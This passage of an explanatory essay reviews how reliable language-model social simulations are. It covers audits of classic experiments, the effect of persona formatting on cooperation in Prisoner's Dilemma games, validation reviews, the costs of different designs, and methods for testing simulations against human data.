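The original prompt told each agent who liked whom and asked whether its new opinion of another agent would be negative or positive. The agents, which ran on Llama 3 70B, often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. These citations are better evidence of recognition than the unawareness test, because they come from the simulation itself. In the revised version, the agents had names and personalities and learned about one another by talking. An agent with two friends who were enemies typically remarked on the tension and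 kept both friends.

The auditors then tested each change separately. Switching to conversation barely changed the share of balanced groups, adding personalities lowered it by 14 points, and concealing the theory lowered it by 26 points, as much as all the changes together. If agents balance their friendships because they have recognised the experiment, having them converse does not prevent it.

This weakens the case for interaction less than it seems to. In the original version, each agent's new opinion affected what the others read in the next round, so the comparison was between two kinds of interaction and can't show what would happen without any. The revision also changed the measurement. Agents in the original chose "negative" or "positive", while in the revised version they wrote freely and a program classified the tone. If the program misread polite criticism as friendship, some of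 the 26 points came from the scoring.

In a telephone game, fifteen agents passed a message along a chain. The original instructions asked them to do so "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the message's similarity to the starting message fell by an estimated 0.011 more per retelling, on a scale where identical messages score 1. This would add up to roughly 0.15 by the end of the chain. A third version told agents to be as inaccurate as possible. The decline in that version did not differ significantly from the decline without the accuracy instruction (p = 0.079), but this is weak evidence that the two are equal.

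Whether the original instruction to be accurate was a mistake depends on what the chain represents. A nurse handing over to the next shift tries to be accurate, so a researcher simulating her can reasonably include that in the prompt. In a study of gossip, the same instruction would produce the accuracy that the researcher then presents as a finding.

**Herd effect.** GPT-4o mini answered 2,152 multiple-choice questions, either with a list of other agents' answers or after a short conversation with peers who favoured a particular answer. The odds of switching to the peers' answer were 1.54 times as high with the list as after the conversation. If 40 percent switched after reading the list, about 30 percent would switch after the conversation.

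The auditors attribute the original result to the model recognising a classic experiment. But the list also shows exactly how many others agree, whereas the agent has to guess this number from a conversation. People might also follow a majority less if they could not see how large it was. Displayed counts can be realistic, since participants in the Music Lab saw download numbers and followed them. However, those numbers came from real earlier participants, while the experimenter wrote the list of answers.

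In the last experiment, a network grew as agents joined one at a time and chose whom to befriend. In the original version, they saw the other agents' names and numbers of friends. In the revised version, each newcomer talked with every existing member and chose based on one-sentence impressions. The auditors used 300 agents, which takes 44,850 conversations, because the original's 2,500 would take over three million.

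Here both versions gave the same broad result: a few agents collected far more friends than the rest, in a pattern compatible with a power law. Above some minimum k, the share of agents with at least k friends is then proportional to 1/k^(α − 1). The estimated α was 1.90 in the original and 2.13 in the revision, so doubling k divides the share by about 1.9 and 2.2 respectively. The difference in α was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval, from −0.37 to 0.84, includes substantial differences.

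The network experiment also illustrates observational equivalence. Agents that see friend counts may choose whoever is popular. In the revised version, agents can't see the counts, so the popular ones must have gained their friends another way, perhaps by joining early or making a good impression on everyone. A researcher who looked only at the distribution of friends would have trouble telling these explanations apart.

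The five comparisons show that the first four results depended on the design, but because none included people, they don't show that the revised agents behave more like humans. The four experiments whose results changed also used models that are now old. A newer model might be less likely to repeat an instruction about confirmation bias, or more likely to recognise Heider's theory.

### The same persona as a list

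It is unsurprising that agents respond to an instruction to show confirmation bias, but their behaviour can also change when the prompt's wording is only reformatted. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, using two agents that played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both had the persona of a strategic player who wants to maximise long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit and stays competitive. The researchers wrote this persona as a short paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. With GPT-5.2, changing the paragraph to a list lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points.

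Their October follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, puts the same drop at 75.2 points, from 98.2 to 23.0 percent. It also compares games between two agents with games against four fixed opponents. One opponent always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random, and one copies the agent's previous move. The table shows by how many percentage points cooperation differed from its level with the paragraph. For the fixed opponents, it gives the average size of the four differences.

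| Model | List: fixed opponents | List: two agents | Table: fixed opponents | Table: two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

The three versions are not worded identically. The paragraph mentions staying competitive at the end of a sentence, while the list has a separate command to "stay strategic and competitive". For GPT-5.2, this command alone does not seem to explain the drop in cooperation, because the table contains the same words and two agents with the table cooperated almost as much as with the paragraph. The layout therefore seems to matter for GPT-5.2. For Gemini, the list and the table had nearly the same effect, so the wording may be responsible.

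Other changes mattered less. Describing defection in moral terms, as exploiting the other player, raised cooperation between GPT-5.2 agents by 19 points. Varying how the record of earlier rounds was presented (as sentences or a table, with or without summary statistics) changed cooperation by at most 6 points. The format of the persona mattered much more than the format of the memory, which would be hard to guess in advance.

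### How repetition enlarges a small difference

Interaction can turn a small difference into a large one. Suppose an agent defects without provocation with probability d in each round, and defects for the rest of the game once the other player has defected. Suppose also that d is 0.01 with one wording of the persona and 0.10 with another.

| Opponent | Cooperation if d = 0.01 | Cooperation if d = 0.10 | Difference |
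|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who always cooperates | 99% | 90% | 9 points |
| Another agent of the same kind | 91% | 45% | 46 points |

An unprovoked defection affects only one round when an agent plays someone who always cooperates, but it soon ends cooperation when two of these agents play each other. The chance that neither agent defects in ten rounds is 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent, with the first wording and 0.90²⁰, or 12 percent, with the second. The wording changed each agent's behaviour only slightly, and the agents' reactions to each other caused the rest of the difference in cooperation.

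Ye and colleagues call this a butterfly effect. It fits the list results for GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini, where the difference was at least twice as large when two agents faced each other as when an agent faced fixed opponents. But for DeepSeek the difference shrank. The table also had the opposite effect to the list on GPT-5.2, with a 59-point difference against fixed opponents and almost none when two agents faced each other.

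Against the opponent that always cooperated, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 more points per round with the table than with the paragraph. Mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points and defecting against a cooperator earns 5, so 2.00 is the largest possible difference. GPT-5.2 must have defected practically every time with the table and cooperated practically every time with the paragraph. When both players were agents that could retaliate, they cooperated with either format. A researcher who tested only pairs of agents would have wrongly concluded that the format made no difference.

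The comparison between fixed opponents and pairs is weaker because the prompts also differed. The prompt described the opponent either as following a fixed policy or as another model-driven player with the same kind of prompt. An agent might cooperate more with an opponent described as similar to itself, regardless of how the two interact. To isolate the effect of interaction, the researchers would have to keep this description the same in both conditions.

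Format can also affect who interacts with whom. In another test in the follow-up, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation used a simulated social network for 15 rounds. Rewriting their profiles from a list to prose hardly changed whether GPT-5.2 agents posted, replied, reposted or did nothing, but the share of their replies and reposts directed at other camps rose by 5 percentage points. By the end, separation between camps was 0.19 lower on a scale from 0 (random mixing) to 1 (complete separation). The rewrite changed more than the layout, because the list gave each agent's opinion as a number from −2 to 2 and the prose gave it in words. Few researchers would expect this choice to affect how divided their simulated society looks.

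### Is this worse than in other research?

All research methods are sensitive to some of the researcher's choices, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. Survey answers depend on wording, and older agent-based models depend on their starting conditions. But social scientists have standard ways to deal with this, such as repeating an analysis with every reasonable combination of choices. Researchers who simulate groups with language models have no such standard, and according to *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, they have not even agreed on how to validate their simulations.

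Sensitivity can also be a finding. When Ye and colleagues connected more like-minded agents at the start, the share of interactions within the same camp rose from 46 to 54 percent. Real networks also differ in this way, so the result shows the conditions under which the simulation produces an echo chamber. Changing a prompt from a list to prose has no counterpart in society, so a conclusion that depends on that change is about the software.

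Measurements of sensitivity can be unstable, so a single robustness check may not be reliable. In the May study, GPT-5.2 agents kept to their own camp significantly more when shown ten posts instead of five, while making them active more often had no significant effect. In the October follow-up, making them active more often had a significant effect and showing them more posts did not. The follow-up used stricter statistical tests, but these can't fully explain the change, because the estimated effect of the extra posts also fell, from 0.030 to 0.001.

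Human participants also guess what an experiment is about. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites a 1959 study of hypnosis by the psychologist Martin Orne, in which the effect appeared only among participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. Experimenters can limit this problem by disguising the purpose, asking participants afterwards what they suspected, and recruiting people who have never heard of the theory. Disguise and questioning also work to some extent with agents, but recruitment doesn't, because agents that run on the same model were all trained on the same textbooks, whatever personas they are given.

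The auditors suggest using models trained only on old texts, such as Talkie-13B, whose training data ends around 1930. Heider published his theory in 1946, so if agents running on such a model still balanced their friendships, they could not be reciting it. They might, however, be poor stand-ins for Ruth and her neighbours, since the model's training data would contain nothing about the past century.

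## How should a researcher choose and check a design?

A researcher should start with the simplest design that could answer her question, because each part she adds to the simulation gives the prompt, the model's training or a default setting another way to shape the result. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models* (Sen, Ahnert and colleagues, 2025) sorts designs partly by whether they have one step or several and whether the agents interact with anything. Both features depend on the researcher's question.

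| Question | Simplest adequate design | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How many residents support a parking charge today? | Single answers | One resident's answer doesn't change another's question |
| Which of two leaflets about it persuades more people? | Single answers, half with each leaflet | The comparison needs no feedback |
| How will drivers react if the charge doubles? | Agents in an environment that collects the charge | Drivers react to what they pay and to how well the alternatives work |
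| Will cycling to work become normal? | Interacting agents and a record of the past | People judge what is normal from what others have done |

A researcher studying the doubled charge could ask simulated drivers whether they would still drive, but this measures only what they say. A simulated environment can deduct the charge from a driver's budget, make the bus late and free up parking spaces when other people stop driving.

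A norm requires a record, which can be in the agents' memories or in the environment, such as an office bicycle rack that fills up as more people cycle.

### One parking charge, three designs

Suppose a town plans to charge 4 pounds a day for parking in the centre, and the council wants to know how many residents will support the charge. A researcher could ask 500 simulated residents once each, which takes 500 calls to the model. If each prompt, with its persona, plan and question, is 300 tokens long and each answer is 10, the survey uses 150,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens.

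She could instead follow one driver, Ruth's neighbour Dennis, for 30 days. Each morning the model outputs his choice to drive, take the bus or walk, and on the last day it also outputs whether he supports the charge. The fixed part of the prompt is 500 tokens long. The program adds each 100-token output to his memory, so the input on day t is 500 + 100(t − 1) tokens, for a total of 58,500 over the 30 days.

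In the third design, 500 residents also talk to one another. Each resident makes three calls a day to the language model, one to choose how to travel and two to write to acquaintances. Over 30 days, each resident makes 90 calls, which average 4,950 input tokens per call. Because results vary between runs, the researcher runs the simulation 20 times with the charge and 20 times without it.

| Design | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
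|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 single answers | 500 | 150,000 | 5,000 | $0.34 |
| Dennis for 30 days | 30 | 58,500 | 3,000 | $0.14 |
| 500 residents who never meet, for 30 days | 15,000 | 29 million | 1.5 million | $71 |
| 500 interacting residents, one run | 45,000 | 223 million | 4.5 million | $482 |
| 500 interacting residents, 40 runs | 1.8 million | 8.9 billion | 180 million | $19,260 |

The costs are based on June 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 ($2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens), which Larooij and Törnberg (2025) quote in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*. Prices have changed since, so the differences between the rows matter more than the amounts.

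In Larooij and Törnberg's example, 100 agents each interact ten times per step for 100 steps. This takes 100,000 calls and costs $100 per run with the same model. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten repetitions of each combination, would cost $100,000, though they put it at half a million, apparently through an arithmetic error. Their example allows only 100 input tokens per call, which leaves almost no room for memory. In the parking simulation, memory accounts for most of the cost. Keeping only the last six entries would cut the input by 78 percent, but residents would remember only the last two days.

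The researcher may not need all these calls. If residents respond only to how many of their acquaintances support the charge, she can store the model's responses as a curve and use it to simulate the town.

Each design also adds assumptions:

- **Single answers** assume that the personas represent the town, that the wording of the question is fair, and that the model answers as such residents would.
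- **Dennis's 30 days** add his budget and his aim, the reliability of the bus, the list of things he can do, and what he remembers.
- **The interacting town** adds who knows whom, who speaks first, what residents see of one another's choices, and how readily they follow others.

The last assumption is especially risky because the models in the simulated music market copied one another far more than people did. Agents in a simulated town might nearly all agree where the residents of a real town would stay divided. If the council only wants to know how many residents support the charge today, the most expensive design could easily give the worst answer.

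### Why validation is hard

Older agent-based models were already hard to validate. Their designers made many assumptions, often with little data to constrain them, and different sets of rules could produce the same pattern. Larooij and Törnberg describe two ways such models have still earned trust. Some were carefully fitted to data about the real system. Others, such as Schelling's, were so simple that anyone could see how the rule produced the pattern.

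Language models make both approaches harder. They have billions of parameters, so they are not simple. They are also difficult to fit to data because nobody can trace an output to its cause, the same prompt can produce different outputs, and the models misrepresent some social groups. Their training data may include the findings that a researcher wants to use as a test.

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies. Of these, 22 relied mainly on subjective assessments, and 15 of those 22 made no other kind of check. Subjective assessments include ratings of believability, sometimes by another language model, and loose comparisons with well-known social patterns such as echo chambers. About half of the 35 studies made some objective comparison with outside evidence, and most relied on a single run. One person classified all the studies, so a second reader might have classified some borderline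 cases differently.

The review concludes that these simulations currently seem unable to contribute theoretical insights or empirical findings, though they may be useful for exploring early ideas. This is a fair criticism of many of the studies it covers, but too strong as a verdict on the method. For example, researchers can recover some of the transparency of a simple rule by measuring how a model's responses change with its inputs.

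The most useful advice is to test whatever the simulation is meant to explain. A simulated driver's convincing complaints about the bus service are not evidence that a £4 charge would make a real driver take the bus.

The position paper *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, calls on the field to consolidate before expanding further, with shared benchmarks, open data and evaluation procedures that others can repeat. It also warns against using unvalidated simulators in high-stakes areas. Shared benchmarks would make studies easier to compare, but later models may be trained on them once they are public. A good score in one setting also may not carry over to another.

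### How different must the agents be?

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, by Zengqing Wu and colleagues, proposes limits based on how much the agents need to differ from one another. A researcher should ask whether she could still answer her question if every agent behaved like the population average. She probably could if she wants to know whether average support for the parking charge rises or falls. But she needs agents that differ to find out whether the town splits into two camps, whether a small minority can change everyone's mind, or whether it matters who speaks first. Wu and colleagues say current models may be unsuitable for such questions.

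The test can mislead because a simulation of identical agents may give the wrong answer. In the threshold model of a rent strike, replacing the tenants with average ones changed the result from a complete strike to no strike. A researcher who asked only whether a strike was possible might think that averages were enough. It is safer to build a simple version with fixed rules, run it with and without differences between the agents, and see whether the answer changes.

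Wu and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of claim. The safest describes a group pattern in words, the next quantifies it, and the riskiest explains what individual agents did. Their example is a game in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 reproduced the most popular human guesses (33, 50 and 66) but chose other numbers much less often than people did. The simulation therefore supports the claim that guesses cluster at certain numbers, but not an estimate of how many people guess 40. If the average is also wrong, researchers may not be able to learn anything reliable about people from the simulation.

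Of the 21 studies Wu and colleagues reviewed, nine asked questions that require large differences between agents, but only four of those nine checked both the average and the spread. Where studies checked the spread, too little variation appeared with several models, with many kinds of persona and at temperatures from 0 to 1.2, so Wu and colleagues attribute this to the models rather than to any particular design choice. But most of the models are old, and design can help. For example, richer prompts reduced the distortions in Park and colleagues' digital twins.

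### Simpler agents and missing parts

A researcher can find out what the language model contributes by replacing it with something simpler. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) does this in a simulation of companies that develop AI models and compete on published benchmark scores. It examines whether keeping a benchmark's contents private brings a model's score closer to how satisfied its users are. Language models make the decisions of the companies, their funders and a regulator in one version of the simulation, and fixed rules make them in the other.

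With language models, privacy narrowed the gap between score and satisfaction on ten of 13 benchmarks and widened it on three. The version with fixed rules produced a change in the same direction on 12 of the 13. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the prompts' wording, but it also means that the language models contributed little to it.

The comparison can't test what the two versions share. Both used the same formula to turn a model's abilities into a score, and if that formula is unrealistic, the versions could agree and both be wrong. In a separate comparison with few runs, the versions disagreed on whether a change made the market more concentrated. The choice of decision-maker matters in that case, but only outside evidence could show which version is more realistic.

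Removing one part of a simulation at a time shows what that part contributes. In this simulation, private benchmarks differed from public ones in how they weighted skills, how late their scores appeared and how noisy those scores were. Dave and colleagues removed the difference in weights and kept the other two. With all three differences, the gap on three benchmarks had widened in all ten runs with language models. Without the difference in weights, each benchmark's gap widened in 40 to 70 percent of runs, which is close to chance. The difference in weights therefore explains why the gap had widened so consistently.

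This method can miss the effect of a part that has a substitute. Suppose simulated residents hear about overcrowded buses both from their neighbours and from a local news page. Removing either source might change nothing, because the other still spreads the news. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the news doesn't matter, when she would have to remove both sources to see its effect. Even that test would only show her how the simulation works, and the real town may work differently.

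### Comparing the whole path

A simulation can reach the right result in the wrong way. *SLALOM* (Lee and Seering, 2026) calls this the "stopped clock" problem and proposes comparing the whole course of a simulation with that of real groups.

One study began with recordings of 15 four-person teams, each of which designed a product over four meetings. For each hundredth of a team's total time, the researchers measured how unequally members shared the talking, how varied the content was, and how closely members matched one another's style. They then defined "gates", ranges within two standard deviations of the teams' average at certain points. Inequality in talking, for instance, averaged 0.48 a quarter of the way through and 0.32 at 70 percent, on a scale where 0 means everyone talks equally. A simulated team that one member dominates to the end would fall outside the later gates.

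Real and simulated groups may go through the same stages at different speeds. Lee and Seering therefore compare them using dynamic time warping, which stretches the time axis to find the best match between two paths. Suppose real support for the parking charge is 40, 50, 60 and 60 percent in four successive months.

| Simulated support | Total difference, month by month | Difference after time warping |
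|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 50, 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 40, 30, 60, 60 | 20 | 20 |

Both simulations end at the right number and score equally in a month-by-month comparison. Time warping can distinguish them because it allows for delays. The first simulation follows the real path a month late, while the second contains a fall that never happened. However, ignoring delays would be a mistake if the council wants to know when support will pass 50 percent.

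Lee and Seering tested their method only on three invented paths, which it ranked as intended, with total differences of 0.049, 0.096 and 0.480. They have not yet shown that it can identify a bad simulation among real simulations. The method also requires frequent measurements of human groups, which are scarce, and it can't handle processes that loop or branch. A set of nearly identical runs could pass every gate by staying close to the average, even though real teams differ.

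Going through the right stages in the right order doesn't show that a simulation probably captures the essential mechanisms. In the example of two songs, each possible sequence of choices is exactly as likely with copying as with a shared, randomly drawn bias, so even a perfect comparison of sequences could not distinguish the two mechanisms.

### Changing the supposed mechanism

Researchers can intervene in a simulation to distinguish between mechanisms that would produce the same path. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (September 2026) describes a procedure for this called RePair. The researcher writes the supposed mechanism as one sentence, adds it to every agent's profile and predicts its effect on a chosen outcome. She then compares each run with a matching run without the sentence, keeping the model, background prompts and starting conditions the same.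 She repeats the comparison with other models and wordings.

One of the paper's four simulations tested whether generosity spreads from group to group. Sixteen agents played a public goods game in groups of four that changed every period, and between periods they saw what the members of their last group had contributed. Adding a sentence such as "You tend to do what the people around you were doing" raised the average contribution by 1.76 credits, from 5.93.

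Contributions were already higher in the first period, before any agent had seen what others gave, so the initial increase must have come from the sentence itself, even though the pattern looks like contagion. Generosity may also have spread later, but to test that, the researchers would have to change what agents see, as Salganik and Watts did when they inverted the songs' popularity ranking.

Another simulation tested whether a willingness to punish others sustains cooperation. When agents were given a sentence about being willing to spend money to make a point, they punished one another 15.6 more times per run than the 6.7 times recorded without it. The share of decisions in which they contributed fell by 2.7 percentage points from 84.8 percent, but the average amount they contributed rose by 1.45 credits. A researcher who chose the outcome afterwards could therefore report either success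 or failure, so the procedure requires her to name it beforehand.

The effects also depend on which sentence represents the mechanism and where it appears in the profile. The researchers wrote 26 versions of a sentence about disliking earning less than others, and half of them shifted the contribution rate in the opposite direction from the prediction. Moving a different sentence, about matching others' expected contributions, from the end of the profile to near the beginning cut its effect from 12 percentage points to about 4. An intervention can show that certain sentences change a simulated group, but the paper says that human data are needed to show whether those sentences represent what happens in people.

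### Testing against real people's messages

The most direct check on individual agents is to compare them with the people they represent. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger did this in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (EACL 2026). They collected posts by American and German politicians on X from the first half of 2023, along with other users' replies. They then had a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, write the replies, either from examples in its prompt or after further training on such messages.

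| Replies | Word overlap: prompt only | Word overlap: trained | Distance in meaning: prompt only | Distance in meaning: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.019 | 0.239 | 2.01 | 1.43 |
| German | 0.005 | 0.021 | 3.86 | 2.89 |

Word overlap is 1 for identical texts, and a smaller distance means a closer match. Training helped much more in English than in German, where the replies remained far from the originals. Münker and colleagues think this difference is mainly due to the amount of data. They had 17.8 million English replies and 185,000 German ones before filtering, and language models also see much more English during their original training. They recommend testing the parts of a simulation before running it, using the simulation only in the setting where its parts were tested, and reporting the test scores alongside the results.

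A separate model predicted whether a user would reply to a post. It was right about 98 percent of the time in English and 70 percent in German. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The English figure may overstate the model's ability, because the researchers counted every unanswered post as one the user had decided to ignore. Many users may never have seen the post, and posts outside a user's usual topics are easy to rule out.

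This test can show that a model writes like certain users in a certain setting, but not what happens when such models reply to one another, because each prediction covers only one message. The data also came from the most active users, who may not resemble the rest.

When a researcher compares a simulation with real data, she should include the feature her question is about. Sen and colleagues imagine simulating a vegan forum on Reddit to find out whether a new moderation rule would make conversations less toxic. Developers train models to avoid insults, so the simulated forum could have no toxicity for the rule to reduce. An overall similarity score might hide this, so the researcher should compare the simulated forum's toxicity with the real forum's throughout the run. She should also check that agents don't go back to sounding like AI assistants after a few rounds.

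### Holding back data

A researcher who adjusts a simulation until it matches the data can't use the same data to test it. Sen and colleagues recommend fitting it to earlier observations and testing it on later ones, ideally from a period when something in the real system changed.

The parking charge would provide such a change. The researcher could fit all three designs to traffic counts and opinion polls from before the charge, record their predictions, and compare them with what happens in the first three months after it starts. She should include an even simpler forecast, such as no change in support. If the interacting town predicts no better than 500 single answers, the council has no reason to pay for the extra model calls. If it predicts better, that is evidence for using it to study similar charges in this town, but the result may not hold in a town with better buses, for example.
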